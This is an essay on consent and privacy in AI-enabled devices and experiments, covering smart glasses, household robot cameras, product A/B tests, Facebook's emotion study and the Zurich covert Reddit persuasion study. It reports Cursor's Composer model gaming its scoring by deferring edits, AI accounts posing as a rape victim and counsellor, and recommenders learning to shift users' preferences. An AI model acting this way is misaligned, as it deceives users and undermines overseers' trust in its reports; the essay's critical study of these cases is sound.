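Smart glasses put strangers in the guest's position every day. They look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, microphones and often an AI assistant that answers questions about what is in front of the wearer. Manufacturers shipped about 2.25 million pairs in the first quarter of 2026, according to market figures in Tom's Guide's *People are using $30 gadgets to spot smart glasses filming them* (2026).

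On 10 September 2026, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describes the tests. Fuchs's staff took apart the 2023 model, intercepted its phone app's traffic and asked Meta for the data it had logged. The only sign of recording is a small white light on the frame. On the first generation, it flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo but only glows dimly when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings. On the second generation, it stays off during such questions. The testers could hardly see the light in sunlight, and indoors it was noticeable only to people who stood close and looked straight at the glasses.

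Wearers could also hide the light. The camera is supposed to stop working if something covers the light, but certain stickers and paints hid it while letting in enough brightness that the sensor didn't detect them. During video, the glasses checked for a cover only at the start, so a wearer could cover the light after that. Meta has since closed the light-covering loophole with new firmware, according to TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*.

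Another German authority reached the opposite conclusion about visibility. The Federal Network Agency enforces Germany's ban on devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording. It inspected the glasses at several distances and in different lighting, and found that a bystander could clearly recognise a recording from up to five metres away. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the agency would not release its notes. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) points out that the Hamburg report does not give the distances and angles of its tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the results differ. The agency's finding is about recordings, so it does not cover cases where the light stays off while an AI assistant analyses a stranger.

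The agency also told the newspaper taz that glasses with a disabled light are illegal, but that the possibility of tampering alone does not justify a ban (*FAQ zu Smart Glasses*). In *Big Brother is watching* (2026), HateAid announced a criminal complaint against Meta, its eyewear partners and several shops. The group wants to ban the current glasses and allow only models that people can recognise at once, for example by a coloured marking around the camera.

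Covert filming can cause serious harm. Researchers at the University of Sydney studied 350 Instagram videos of men approaching women, filmed from the man's point of view, often with smart glasses. In the main category, the recording was not apparent in 96.7% of the videos, and 62.7% of the women were visibly uncomfortable, according to Reader.gr's *«Η αόρατη παρενόχληση»*. The researchers chose videos of this kind, so the figures do not measure how often wearers film people secretly.

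### Why asking afterwards is too late

Fuchs also examined whether a wearer could obtain valid consent from bystanders. He relied on a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case involving a Swedish transit authority and body cameras. People must receive the essential facts, such as who is filming them and why, when the camera collects their data. A dim light does not give them these facts. The wearer would have to announce the recording aloud, wear a visible sign or otherwise make sure people understand. Bystanders would also need to know that Meta's AI may receive the data and that Meta may train models on it. Few wearers would explain all this to strangers in public. Fuchs therefore concluded, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), that wearers may "generally" not record anyone outside their close family and friends.

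The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects companies to have the same difficulty. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the Board considers consent invalid if the company obtains it after the recording. Consent releases someone from a duty, but a robot that has filmed a guest's arrival without consent has already breached that duty. If Maya's robot asks over dessert whether it may keep the clip, the guest can forgive the filming and permit the storage, but neither means the guest agreed to be filmed.

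### Who has to ask

The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, deals mainly with who is responsible. It contains only "preliminary reflections" and does not bind companies, as Rijo (2026) notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*. Under the GDPR, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. For smart glasses, the controller may be the wearer, the manufacturer, the company that runs the assistant, or several of them jointly.

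A private wearer often has no duties under the GDPR because its household exemption covers purely personal activities. These include sending a photo to one friend or using the glasses to translate a conversation in private, but not posting the photo on a public account or using the glasses at work. The exemption does not cover the companies, even when it covers the wearer. If the assistant analyses a picture of a street to answer the wearer's question, its provider may be responsible for using the data of everyone in the picture, and should not rely on the wearer to inform them. By the same reasoning, the operator of Maya's robot could not meet its duties to her guests by telling Maya in the terms to warn them.

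Training also changes the wearer's legal position. Since 2025, Meta has trained its models on European users' exchanges with its assistant unless they object. Fuchs concluded that a wearer who leaves this setting on can no longer claim the household exemption, because the data goes to a technology company for its own purposes. The wearer and Meta become joint controllers, and both need a legal ground for using the bystanders' data. Fuchs found that neither consent nor legitimate interest would realistically provide one. The bystanders do not know about the training, have no relationship with Meta and cannot object before it has their data. The account holders in the Cologne case, by contrast, had made their own posts public and could object in advance.

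Meta's opt-out gives the choice to the wrong person. The wearer decides whether the company may learn from a stranger's face, while the stranger gets only a more cumbersome objection procedure that does not apply retroactively. People may also see the images. According to heise online's *Meta Ray-Bans*, a US lawsuit accuses Meta of misleading customers, who could not have inferred from the slogan "built for your privacy" that data labellers in Kenya would receive videos from the glasses.

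Fuchs's staff also found tables with names such as "face" and "face_group" in the app's database, which matters because the capacity rule forbids unconsented power even when nobody uses it. The tables were empty, and the testers found no sign that the glasses were identifying anyone. But in June 2026, before Meta changed the software, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED had reported that face recognition software was present and that users could activate it. A passer-by who trusts the glasses not to recognise her must also trust that the next update won't enable them to.

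### What wearers offer and what bystanders want

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wearers of camera glasses would behave considerately by surveying 232 current or potential wearers and 293 potential bystanders in China. Each participant used seven-point scales to rate six scenes in which someone filmed with the glasses: on a street with travel companions, among strangers in a shopping mall, in a work meeting, in a hospital, at a private party with friends, and in a gym.

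On average, wearers rated recording as reasonable in all six scenes, from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym. Bystanders' concern for their own privacy averaged 5.07, while wearers' concern about affecting bystanders averaged 4.59. This gap was widest at the private party, at 0.79 points, which suggests that hosts are poor judges of what even their friends will accept. Bystanders also wanted more control over sharing and more requests for consent beforehand than wearers would offer. Both of these gaps were largest in the gym.

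Wang and colleagues call these differences structural, which is stronger than the data justify, since the average difference was only half a point and the wearers were far from indifferent. The samples also differed, with wearers recruited from enthusiast groups and bystanders from university mailing lists. The results on the light are more striking, because only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered it sufficient, even though all of them had just read an explanation of what it means. Strangers on a street get no such explanation. In an American survey, only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses, and only 4% of owners always told people nearby that they were recording, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables*.

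### Technical protections and their assumptions

Engineers have proposed many ways to protect bystanders. Wang and colleagues asked ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, to assess 12 of these methods. The interviews revealed conflicts that better engineering alone would not remove.

Louder signals are the simplest improvement, and 71.7% of bystanders in the survey favoured a sound. But a signal protects people only if they notice it, understand it and can leave or object, and a robot that beeped before every recording would soon disrupt a social gathering. Bystanders can also look for cameras themselves. Phone apps such as Zuckoff detect the Bluetooth signals of smart glasses, but its developers warn that glasses can stop sending these signals after pairing with a phone. The app can therefore miss glasses that are recording, and it can also alert people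 to glasses that are not. Such apps also leave bystanders to detect cameras they never asked for.

A guest could refuse recording by raising a palm or wearing a printed marker, and the device would stop. The camera would have to observe the guest to detect the refusal, though a robot could look for gestures without storing anything. People would also have to know the gesture, and every manufacturer would have to honour it. The absence of a gesture would not show consent, since most guests will not have heard of the scheme.

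Remembering a refusal is harder than detecting one. If a guest says no in March, the robot can recognise her in June only by storing a description of her face, which means keeping data about someone who refused. The robot could instead store only the faces of people who have agreed and treat everyone else as refusing, but it would still have to measure each newcomer's face to check for a match. The GDPR's strictest rules apply to using such measurements to identify someone, so it is simpler to ask guests again at each visit or give those who agree a badge.

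With blurring by default, software hides every face unless the person agrees to appear. Some of Meta's software already masks faces in certain images before storing them. The protection depends on finding every face. If the software finds a given face in 99% of video frames and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses the face at least once in a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. One clear frame may be enough to identify the person. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when someone turns sideways, so some clips would hide the face throughout and others would show it for seconds at a time. Voices, tattoos and a family's living room can also identify people.

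Some systems try to blur only uninvolved people. One prototype, BystandAR, uses eye tracking and the direction of sounds to identify whom the wearer is interacting with, and protects everyone else. That is reasonable when the wearer needs to see the person in front of them, but that person has not consented to being recorded just by talking to the wearer.

A system can restore a face after its owner agrees only if it has kept the original. Even if it encrypts the original so that only the guest's approval unlocks it, it has still recorded the guest without consent and is asking afterwards. Designers have to choose between keeping the footage so that guests can agree later and discarding it so that a refusal takes effect from the start. Discarding it means Maya loses some pictures, but it is better for guests, because those who refuse don't have to trust that someone will delete the footage.

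A device that processes images itself can delete them quickly. Maya's robot could turn each image into a note such as "person, 1.2 metres ahead", steer by the note and delete the image within a second. This protects people only if the notes are harmless. The app for Meta's glasses logged the text of the assistant's answers, and a sentence like "the woman on the sofa looks pregnant" reveals more than many photographs. When users deleted their chats, the same queries remained in a separate voice log in another menu. The maker must also be willing to give up footage it would like to train on, and must not reverse that decision in an update, but a guest can't check either of these.

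### Cameras that cannot be switched off

An indicator light is almost useless on a household robot that relies on cameras to avoid obstacles. People can walk around with the camera in their glasses off, but the robot needs its cameras whenever it moves. Its light would be on all evening, and guests would learn nothing from it. A robot should therefore signal when it stores images or sends them out of the house, and its makers should build it to move around without doing either. A robot can also film people without anyone choosing to look at them, as a person wearing glasses does. Maya's robot, for example, may film her father half dressed because the laundry basket is in his room.

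Developers can also train robots on first-person video, which people record by wearing a camera on the head or chest while they cook, clean or pack boxes. Wearers know they are recording, so they are better informed than bystanders, but they may be less free to refuse. Suppose the agency that employs Maya's cleaner asks its staff to wear cameras, and a robot company buys the video. The cleaner may worry that the agency will give her fewer shifts if she refuses, or that the video will train the machine that replaces her.

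The survey by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence of this pressure. In most scenes, between 10% and 15% of bystanders expected to accept the recording passively, but in the work meeting 35% did. Some may have seen a better reason for recording a meeting. But the result also fits the EDPB's long-standing doubt that employees can freely refuse cameras, so an employer should not treat a lack of objections as agreement.

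The cleaner's consent is free only if the agency offers the same shifts and basic pay without the camera. Extra pay for wearing one doesn't necessarily invalidate her consent, since people can freely agree to extra work for extra money. But it becomes a penalty for refusing if the agency lowers the basic rate at the same time. She also needs to know about the sale to the robot company, because her agreement to video for training new cleaners doesn't cover training robots. The agency should let her stop the recording at any moment without giving a reason, since she may need to phone her doctor halfway through a job.

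Even if the cleaner's consent is valid, it covers only her. The camera on her chest also films Maya's kitchen, the letters on the table and Maya's father. Maya can refuse to have the camera in her home, but her father may be unable to understand what he would be agreeing to. People who record themselves at home for a fee have more choice than the cleaner, but they also film their families. A careful buyer of such video would require consent from everyone in the household and reject footage from homes where someone cannot give it.

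### Asking the environment

A system can ask each person for consent at a dinner party but not on a crowded street. It could instead base permission on the place, people's roles, social norms or terms that people have published in advance. Each of these approaches has to work for the dinner guest, who is in somebody else's home, did not choose the robot and cannot easily leave.

Some rules on recording already depend on place, and most are bans. Norway has temporarily banned smart glasses in parks, schools, hospitals and playgrounds, according to Cybernews' *EU privacy watchdog raises concerns over privacy risks of smart glasses*. The Austrian government has announced limits in selected sensitive places. According to *Umfrage zeigt* (2026), the campaign group #aufstehn considers these too narrow. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), an interview study for the EDPB, also discusses locations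 of "implicit consent", where people find filming acceptable. A swimming pool can forbid cameras for everyone, because no swimmer loses anything they were entitled to, but it cannot consent to filming on the swimmers' behalf. Likewise, a sign on Maya's door informs a guest, but a guest who has driven for an hour and walks in without a word has not consented. Mentioning the robot in the invitation and offering to keep it in another room would give the guest a real choice.

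Roles are useful for setting defaults. The robot might store images of residents who have agreed, blur visitors and never store images of children. Roles can also justify filming without consent. Fuchs thought that a blind wearer's interest in finding their way might outweigh a bystander's objection, partly because a cane or a guide dog often makes the wearer recognisable, but that this had to be judged case by case. The robot can infer little about a guest's wishes from their role, because "visitor" covers both an old friend who loves being photographed and a colleague who is hiding from a violent former partner. The default for visitors therefore has to suit the colleague, and the friend can ask for an exception.

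The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the social norms of its context. Those norms depend on the context, the roles of the people involved and the "transmission principle", the condition on which information passes from one person to another. A flow can violate them by revealing something inappropriate to the setting or by spreading information too far. Suppose a guest at dinner tells Maya, as a friend, about his divorce, on the understanding that she will keep it to herself. If the robot sends the conversation to its operator, the recipient and the condition both change, so the flow violates the norm even if nobody ever listens to it.

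This explains the guest's complaint better than secrecy does, since he told the story aloud at a table of eight. A robot could partly apply it by not using anything it hears at dinner for any purpose outside the house. But norms for new devices are unsettled, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined the transmission principles for constant capture. Norms also adapt to practice. If most homes had recording robots in ten years, guests would expect them, and a system that inferred permission from expectations would infer more of it every year without anyone having agreed. Cybernews' *How to fight smart glasses surveillance, according to an Oxford philosopher* reports Carissa Véliz's argument that bystanders should object, because wearers who hear a polite refusal a few times may leave the glasses at home. This could work for glasses that people recognise, but it puts the greatest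 burden on those who find confrontation hardest.

A licence would come from the guest. Anna's phone could broadcast standing terms, for example that robots may detect her but not store her image or voice, much as a website publishes its terms for crawlers. Research systems such as I-Pic and Cardea let people transmit their privacy preferences wirelessly. Of the four, only a licence records the guest's own decision. It can be specific, and she can change it whenever she likes. It would need a standard that all manufacturers follow. The signal would also have to vary, because a constant one could be used to track her.

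Guests who broadcast nothing are the harder case. If robots treated silence as permission, as crawlers do on most websites, the scheme would be an opt-out, and it would leave children, older people and anyone whose battery had run out unprotected. If robots treat silence as refusal, these guests are only left out of the pictures, and the robot can still ask them at the door.

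## Learning by trying things out on people

A robot that watches people without permission can invade their privacy, and one that experiments on them without permission also decides what happens to them. Filming a dinner guest changes the evening very little, but when a robot tries a lamp instead of music to wake Maya's father, it changes his morning in order to learn from it.

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post opinions for others to argue against, draw a similar line. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they gladly give researchers data but object to researchers "actively manipulating members". They considered it acceptable that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. Research that only observes people can still harm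 them, however. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors retracted it because it had distressed the online community concerned.

### Why a system sends some people the worse message

Suppose a pharmacy's app reminds patients to renew their prescriptions. Its usual message gets 10% of them to renew the same day, and a new one would get 12%, but nobody knows that yet. If the app sends each message to 100 patients, there is about a 29% chance that the old one will get more renewals by luck. In that case, an app that always sent the message with the better record would stick with the old one and never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

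The app therefore has to keep sending some patients, perhaps one in ten, the message that looks worse. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler with several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who can find out which pays best only by playing them all.

By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the app needs about 3,800 patients per message to tell 12% from 10%. The 3,800 who get the old message renew about 76 fewer prescriptions that day than they would have with the new one. A better algorithm can reduce this loss by moving patients to the new message as evidence builds up. It cannot eliminate the loss, because at the start there is no evidence about which message is worse. Most of the benefit goes to people who use the app later.

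The coding tool Cursor has explored on a much larger scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The training method lets the model behave partly at random and reinforces whatever users accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. Each training step needs data from the latest version, so the company must release that version to users before taking the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

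*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was training Composer, a model that writes and edits code, in a similar way and could release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, which gives each of two versions to a random group, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company ran benchmark tests before each release, but the model still learned to exploit the scoring. It put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring. A household robot could likewise learn to ask permission whether or not it is unsure, because asking scores well.

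Programmers use Cursor because they want good suggestions, and they can reject any it makes, so these experiments pose little risk to each user. The same method would be more troubling in a system that could score higher by changing what people want.

### How asking changes the answer

The pharmacy could ask patients to join a test of its reminders. Those who agree are probably better organised than those who ignore the request, and may renew on time whichever message they get. Some may also renew because they know the pharmacy is tracking renewals. And if the request explains that the app is comparing a friendly message with a stern one, patients may not take the stern one seriously.

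If the app assigns volunteers to messages at random, it still measures a real difference among the volunteers, though perhaps not the difference it would find among everyone else. Knowing about the test affects both groups, so some of that effect cancels out. Telling people exactly what is being tested distorts the results most, especially when the test involves a disguise. For example, readers might discount a comment on r/ChangeMyView if it said that an AI had written it.

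Researchers can often get participants to agree not to be told whether they are talking to a person or an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), everyone gave informed consent to take part, but the researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the researchers revealed the persuader's identity at the end, along with the correct answers to the quiz questions the persuaders had argued about.

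### Which research rules apply to companies

The Common Rule, the US policy for research that federal agencies conduct or fund, normally requires researchers to explain a study's purpose, procedures and risks, and to get consent. An institutional review board, a committee that assesses research plans, must first approve the study. The board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk (no more than people meet in daily life), if researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and if the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must then tell participants about the study afterwards, which is called debriefing. Clinical trials often also have stopping rules, which require researchers to end the trial early if, for example, one treatment is clearly worse.

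Most of this does not bind a company that tests its own product. Verma (2014) noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. American drug companies, however, need consent and a review board for their trials, whoever pays for them. The EU's AI Act also requires consent when companies test certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in real-world conditions. It exempts law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test. The pharmacy's reminders would fall under neither set of rules, though in Europe the GDPR would still govern the patients' data.

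The *Belmont Report* (1979), on which the American rules are based, distinguishes practice, which aims to help a particular person, from research, which aims at general knowledge. A carer who tries a lamp one morning and music the next is doing practice. Maya's robot is too, if it tries only what a considerate carer would try and stops when her father gets upset. But if the operator has the robot use the lamp because it lacks data on lamps, and pools the results from 10,000 homes to train its next model, the operator is doing research on a man who cannot consent.

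### Facebook's experiment on emotions

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who published the results in *PNAS* in June 2014, wanted to know whether emotions spread through text alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. One group then saw fewer of their friends' positive posts in the News Feed, the main page of the site, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time the feed loaded, the software left out each such post with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the user. Each group had a control group, from whose feeds the software left out a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

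When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter on a site of Facebook's size, where they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But the words people write are only weak evidence of how they feel.

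Facebook did not tell these users about the experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of the site's Data Use Policy, when they opened their accounts, as informed consent. That acceptance was not specific, because users could not have learned from a general policy that Facebook might hide their friends' cheerful posts for a week to see whether the users became gloomier.

Cornell University's review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes, although two of the three researchers had been at Cornell and helped to design it. After the public objected, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

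### The University of Zurich's covert test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members. When a comment changes a member's mind, the member can award it a "delta", so the forum had a ready-made measure of persuasion. The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that they assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

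- Generic replies used only the text of the post.
- Personalised replies also used the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

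| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%. This cruder figure is still well above the human rate, though not directly comparable. The table also shows that profiling people, the most intrusive part of the study, produced no measurable gain over generic replies.

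Nobody told the forum's members that they were in an experiment. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They found that 43% claimed that the writer had some identity or experience. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had checked every comment for harm, but according to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

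The researchers' summary says the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* adds that the researchers never sought approval for the switch to personalised replies.

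The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers apologised, gave up publishing the results and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee plans stricter reviews and wants to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

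The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible". That may be true of labelling each comment, but they could have asked the moderators beforehand. The moderators would probably have refused, since the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but that was no reason not to ask. Their claim that the study posed minimal risk is also weak. People who post on this forum expect arguments from strangers, but not from an AI posing as a rape victim.

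### The defence of platform testing

Facebook always imposes some version of its feed on people. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that the feed leaves out many posts, and that the company continually tests how it ranks the rest. Nobody consented to the old ranking either, so it is hard to see why comparing it with another should need special permission. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the intuition that it does the "A/B illusion". She and her colleagues found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) that people often disapprove of a randomised test even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A consent rule that covered tests but not launches might also lead companies to release changes untested, exposing every user to a mistake that a test might have confined to 1% of them.

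This defence works only if the company could properly impose either version on everyone. The pharmacy could properly send all its customers either of its two reminders. The defence doesn't cover the Zurich comments, because nobody may make a policy of posing as a rape victim to win arguments. Facebook's experiment is harder to judge. The company could have shown everyone fewer cheerful posts, but a policy of doing so to see whether people became sadder would be objectionable.

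Exploration also differs from ordinary product choices once evidence accumulates. At the start, the pharmacy has no reason to think either message is worse, a state medical researchers call equipoise. Later, the app knowingly sends some patients the message that is probably worse. A stopping rule addresses this better than a consent form because it ends the test when the evidence is strong enough.

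Critics can add that a test teaches the company how people react, which may give it more power over them than either version of the feed would. Users never consented to the old feed, but that may be a complaint about the company's power over them, in which case it can hardly justify an experiment that increases that power. For ordinary tests with low stakes, such as the wording of a reminder, it seems enough to tell users that tests happen and publish the results. A test that deceives people, or aims to change their moods or beliefs, should require consent.

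### Substitutes for asking everyone each time

A company can recruit a standing panel of volunteers who agree to be in tests without knowing when one is running or what it varies. The comparison of the pharmacy's messages needs about 7,600 people, so an app with a million users would need fewer than 1% of them to volunteer. Volunteers may react differently from other users, which the company could check by comparing their ordinary behaviour with everyone else's. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report suggested that the Zurich researchers could have set up their own forum with permissive rules, though it would probably have attracted too few people. Maya's father could not join a panel, so the robot should only try methods with him that have proved harmless with volunteers.

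Limiting the size of changes reduces the harm to each person but increases the number of people in the test. If the new reminder gets 11% of patients to renew instead of 12%, the app needs about 14,700 patients per message instead of 3,800. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with depression whose feed loses its cheerful posts. So companies also need to limit the kind of change, for example by banning false identities.

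Simulated users are most useful for discarding bad versions of an AI system before volunteers try the rest. Jackson and colleagues write that simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer and inevitably introduces errors. Developers also need real people to check the simulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes both a simulated target of persuasion and a study of human participants, who gave informed consent and could stop at any time.

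People can also consent to a class of experiments. The same reader took this idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argues that a public can approve a type of secret, such as war plans, without hearing each one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, and the researchers corrected the false claims for exposed participants before they left. The pharmacy could ask patients whether it may vary the wording and timing of their reminders for a year, but never the medical content. It could also send them a yearly report of what it tried. Patients who refused would get the standard message and keep the app.

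This is specific enough to be valid consent, unlike Facebook's general policy. Such consent would not have been enough on r/ChangeMyView, even if every member who received an AI reply had given it, because other people reading the thread would also have believed the invented rape victim was real. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with the whole community.

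## Influence, and consent that the system has itself shaped

Maya's robot has been in her house for three years, and its software predicts her answers well. Its maker wants permission to keep recordings from the kitchen. She will say no if the robot asks on Monday morning, when she is late for work, and yes if it asks on Friday evening, just after it has found her lost keys. The question is honest and the answer is her own in both cases, but whoever chooses when to ask determines which answer she gives.

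The AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar describes the general problem in *Consent across power differentials*. Someone who has a lot of control over another person, and wants to respect that person's wishes, needs some sign of what those wishes are. But the person in control can produce any such sign, even inadvertently. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, say and do in different settings. If the babysitter wants the child to ask for a bath, leaving a toy boat in sight may be enough. The babysitter can't avoid influencing the child by doing nothing, because the boat has to be either in sight or out of sight, and the babysitter knows what the child will say in either case.

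Familiar cases of this kind, such as advertising and colonial rule, mostly involve people who put their own aims first. Kumar thinks a hard problem remains even when the powerful party acts out of love. The usual conditions for valid consent miss it, since nobody has lied to the child or threatened her. The powerful party need not be physically strong, because Kumar also counts allies, speed, intelligence and private knowledge as forms of power. The robot's software holds far more information about Maya than she has about it.

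Part of Kumar's answer is that consent cannot be a single exchange of information and agreement followed by an act. People also need recourse, which means room to object later, change their minds, and realise things they could not have foreseen when they agreed. If Maya can withdraw on Saturday and have the recordings deleted, it matters much less that the robot asked on Friday. But this works only if the robot does not try to influence her second thoughts. Software that can predict when she will agree can also predict when she will regret it, and can find something else of hers just in time to keep her from withdrawing. Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but doubts that anyone can remove the difference completely.

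### How a learning system comes to steer people

A system can acquire this kind of influence without anyone intending it. Suppose the robot also chooses what Maya watches each evening, and its training reward is the mark out of ten that she gives each programme. She likes documentaries and gives them 6. She gives reality shows 2 at first, but after ten evenings of them her tastes change and she gives them 9. Over n evenings, documentaries earn 6n points, while switching her to reality shows earns 2 × 10 + 9(n − 10), or 9n − 70. The switch has earned more in total by the 24th evening, and after a year it has earned 3,215 points against 2,190.

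Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the robot will learn to make the switch if it happens to try it during training. Maya would have refused the change beforehand, because she doesn't want to become someone who spends her evenings that way, but afterwards she approves of it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, R, which gives the value of each action to them. Carroll and colleagues let R depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In simplified form, a recommender that collects ratings as it goes maximises

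Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step. Since the system's actions affect θₜ, changing the person is one more way to raise the total. The objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the person's state of mind develop differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing.

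Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after changing. They prove that the incentive always appears over a long enough period if the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it. Maya's case meets this condition, with a score of 9 after the change and 6 without it.

### Whose consent counts

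Maya's two answers conflict, so designers have to decide whose marks to follow. Suppose that after the switch she would give documentaries only 3.

| Whose marks count | Documentaries | Quarrel shows | What the robot plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya before the switch | 6 | 2 | Documentaries |
| Maya after the switch | 3 | 9 | Quarrel shows |
| Maya at each moment | 6 | 9 | Quarrel shows |
| Both, each with a veto on changes | 6 and 3 | 2 and 9 | Documentaries |

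The earlier Maya has the better claim, because consent has to come before the act and the robot had not yet altered her tastes. But always following the earlier self would do harm. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that counted only his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and then keep him at it once he hated it. Following later preferences can also do harm. In another of their examples, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system learned his preferences after his conversion, following them would mean showing him conspiracy theories forever, and drawing him back if he lost interest.

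The later Maya has tried both kinds of evening, so she is better placed to compare them. But the switch produced her approval, so her approval cannot justify the switch. Otherwise, any change that altered someone deeply enough would be justified by the approval it produced. In Bob's case, the system gives up little to produce that approval. If it converts him, it loses 100 points at the first step, because the original Bob hates the videos, and gains 100 at each later step, so its total is positive from the third step on.

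Carroll and colleagues propose giving both selves a veto. Under their rule, a system may act only if the person, in every state of mind the system could bring about, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This protects Maya from the switch, but it also forbids much else, because a system that could produce many strange versions of Maya has to satisfy all of them. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

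Relying instead on what Maya would agree to if she thought the matter through calmly, with all the facts, gives only predicted consent. Nobody can ask that version of her, so someone has to decide what counts as good reflection and then forecast its result. Serving a person's ideal self can also push the real person away from that ideal, as happened when Derek's assistant served his ambition.

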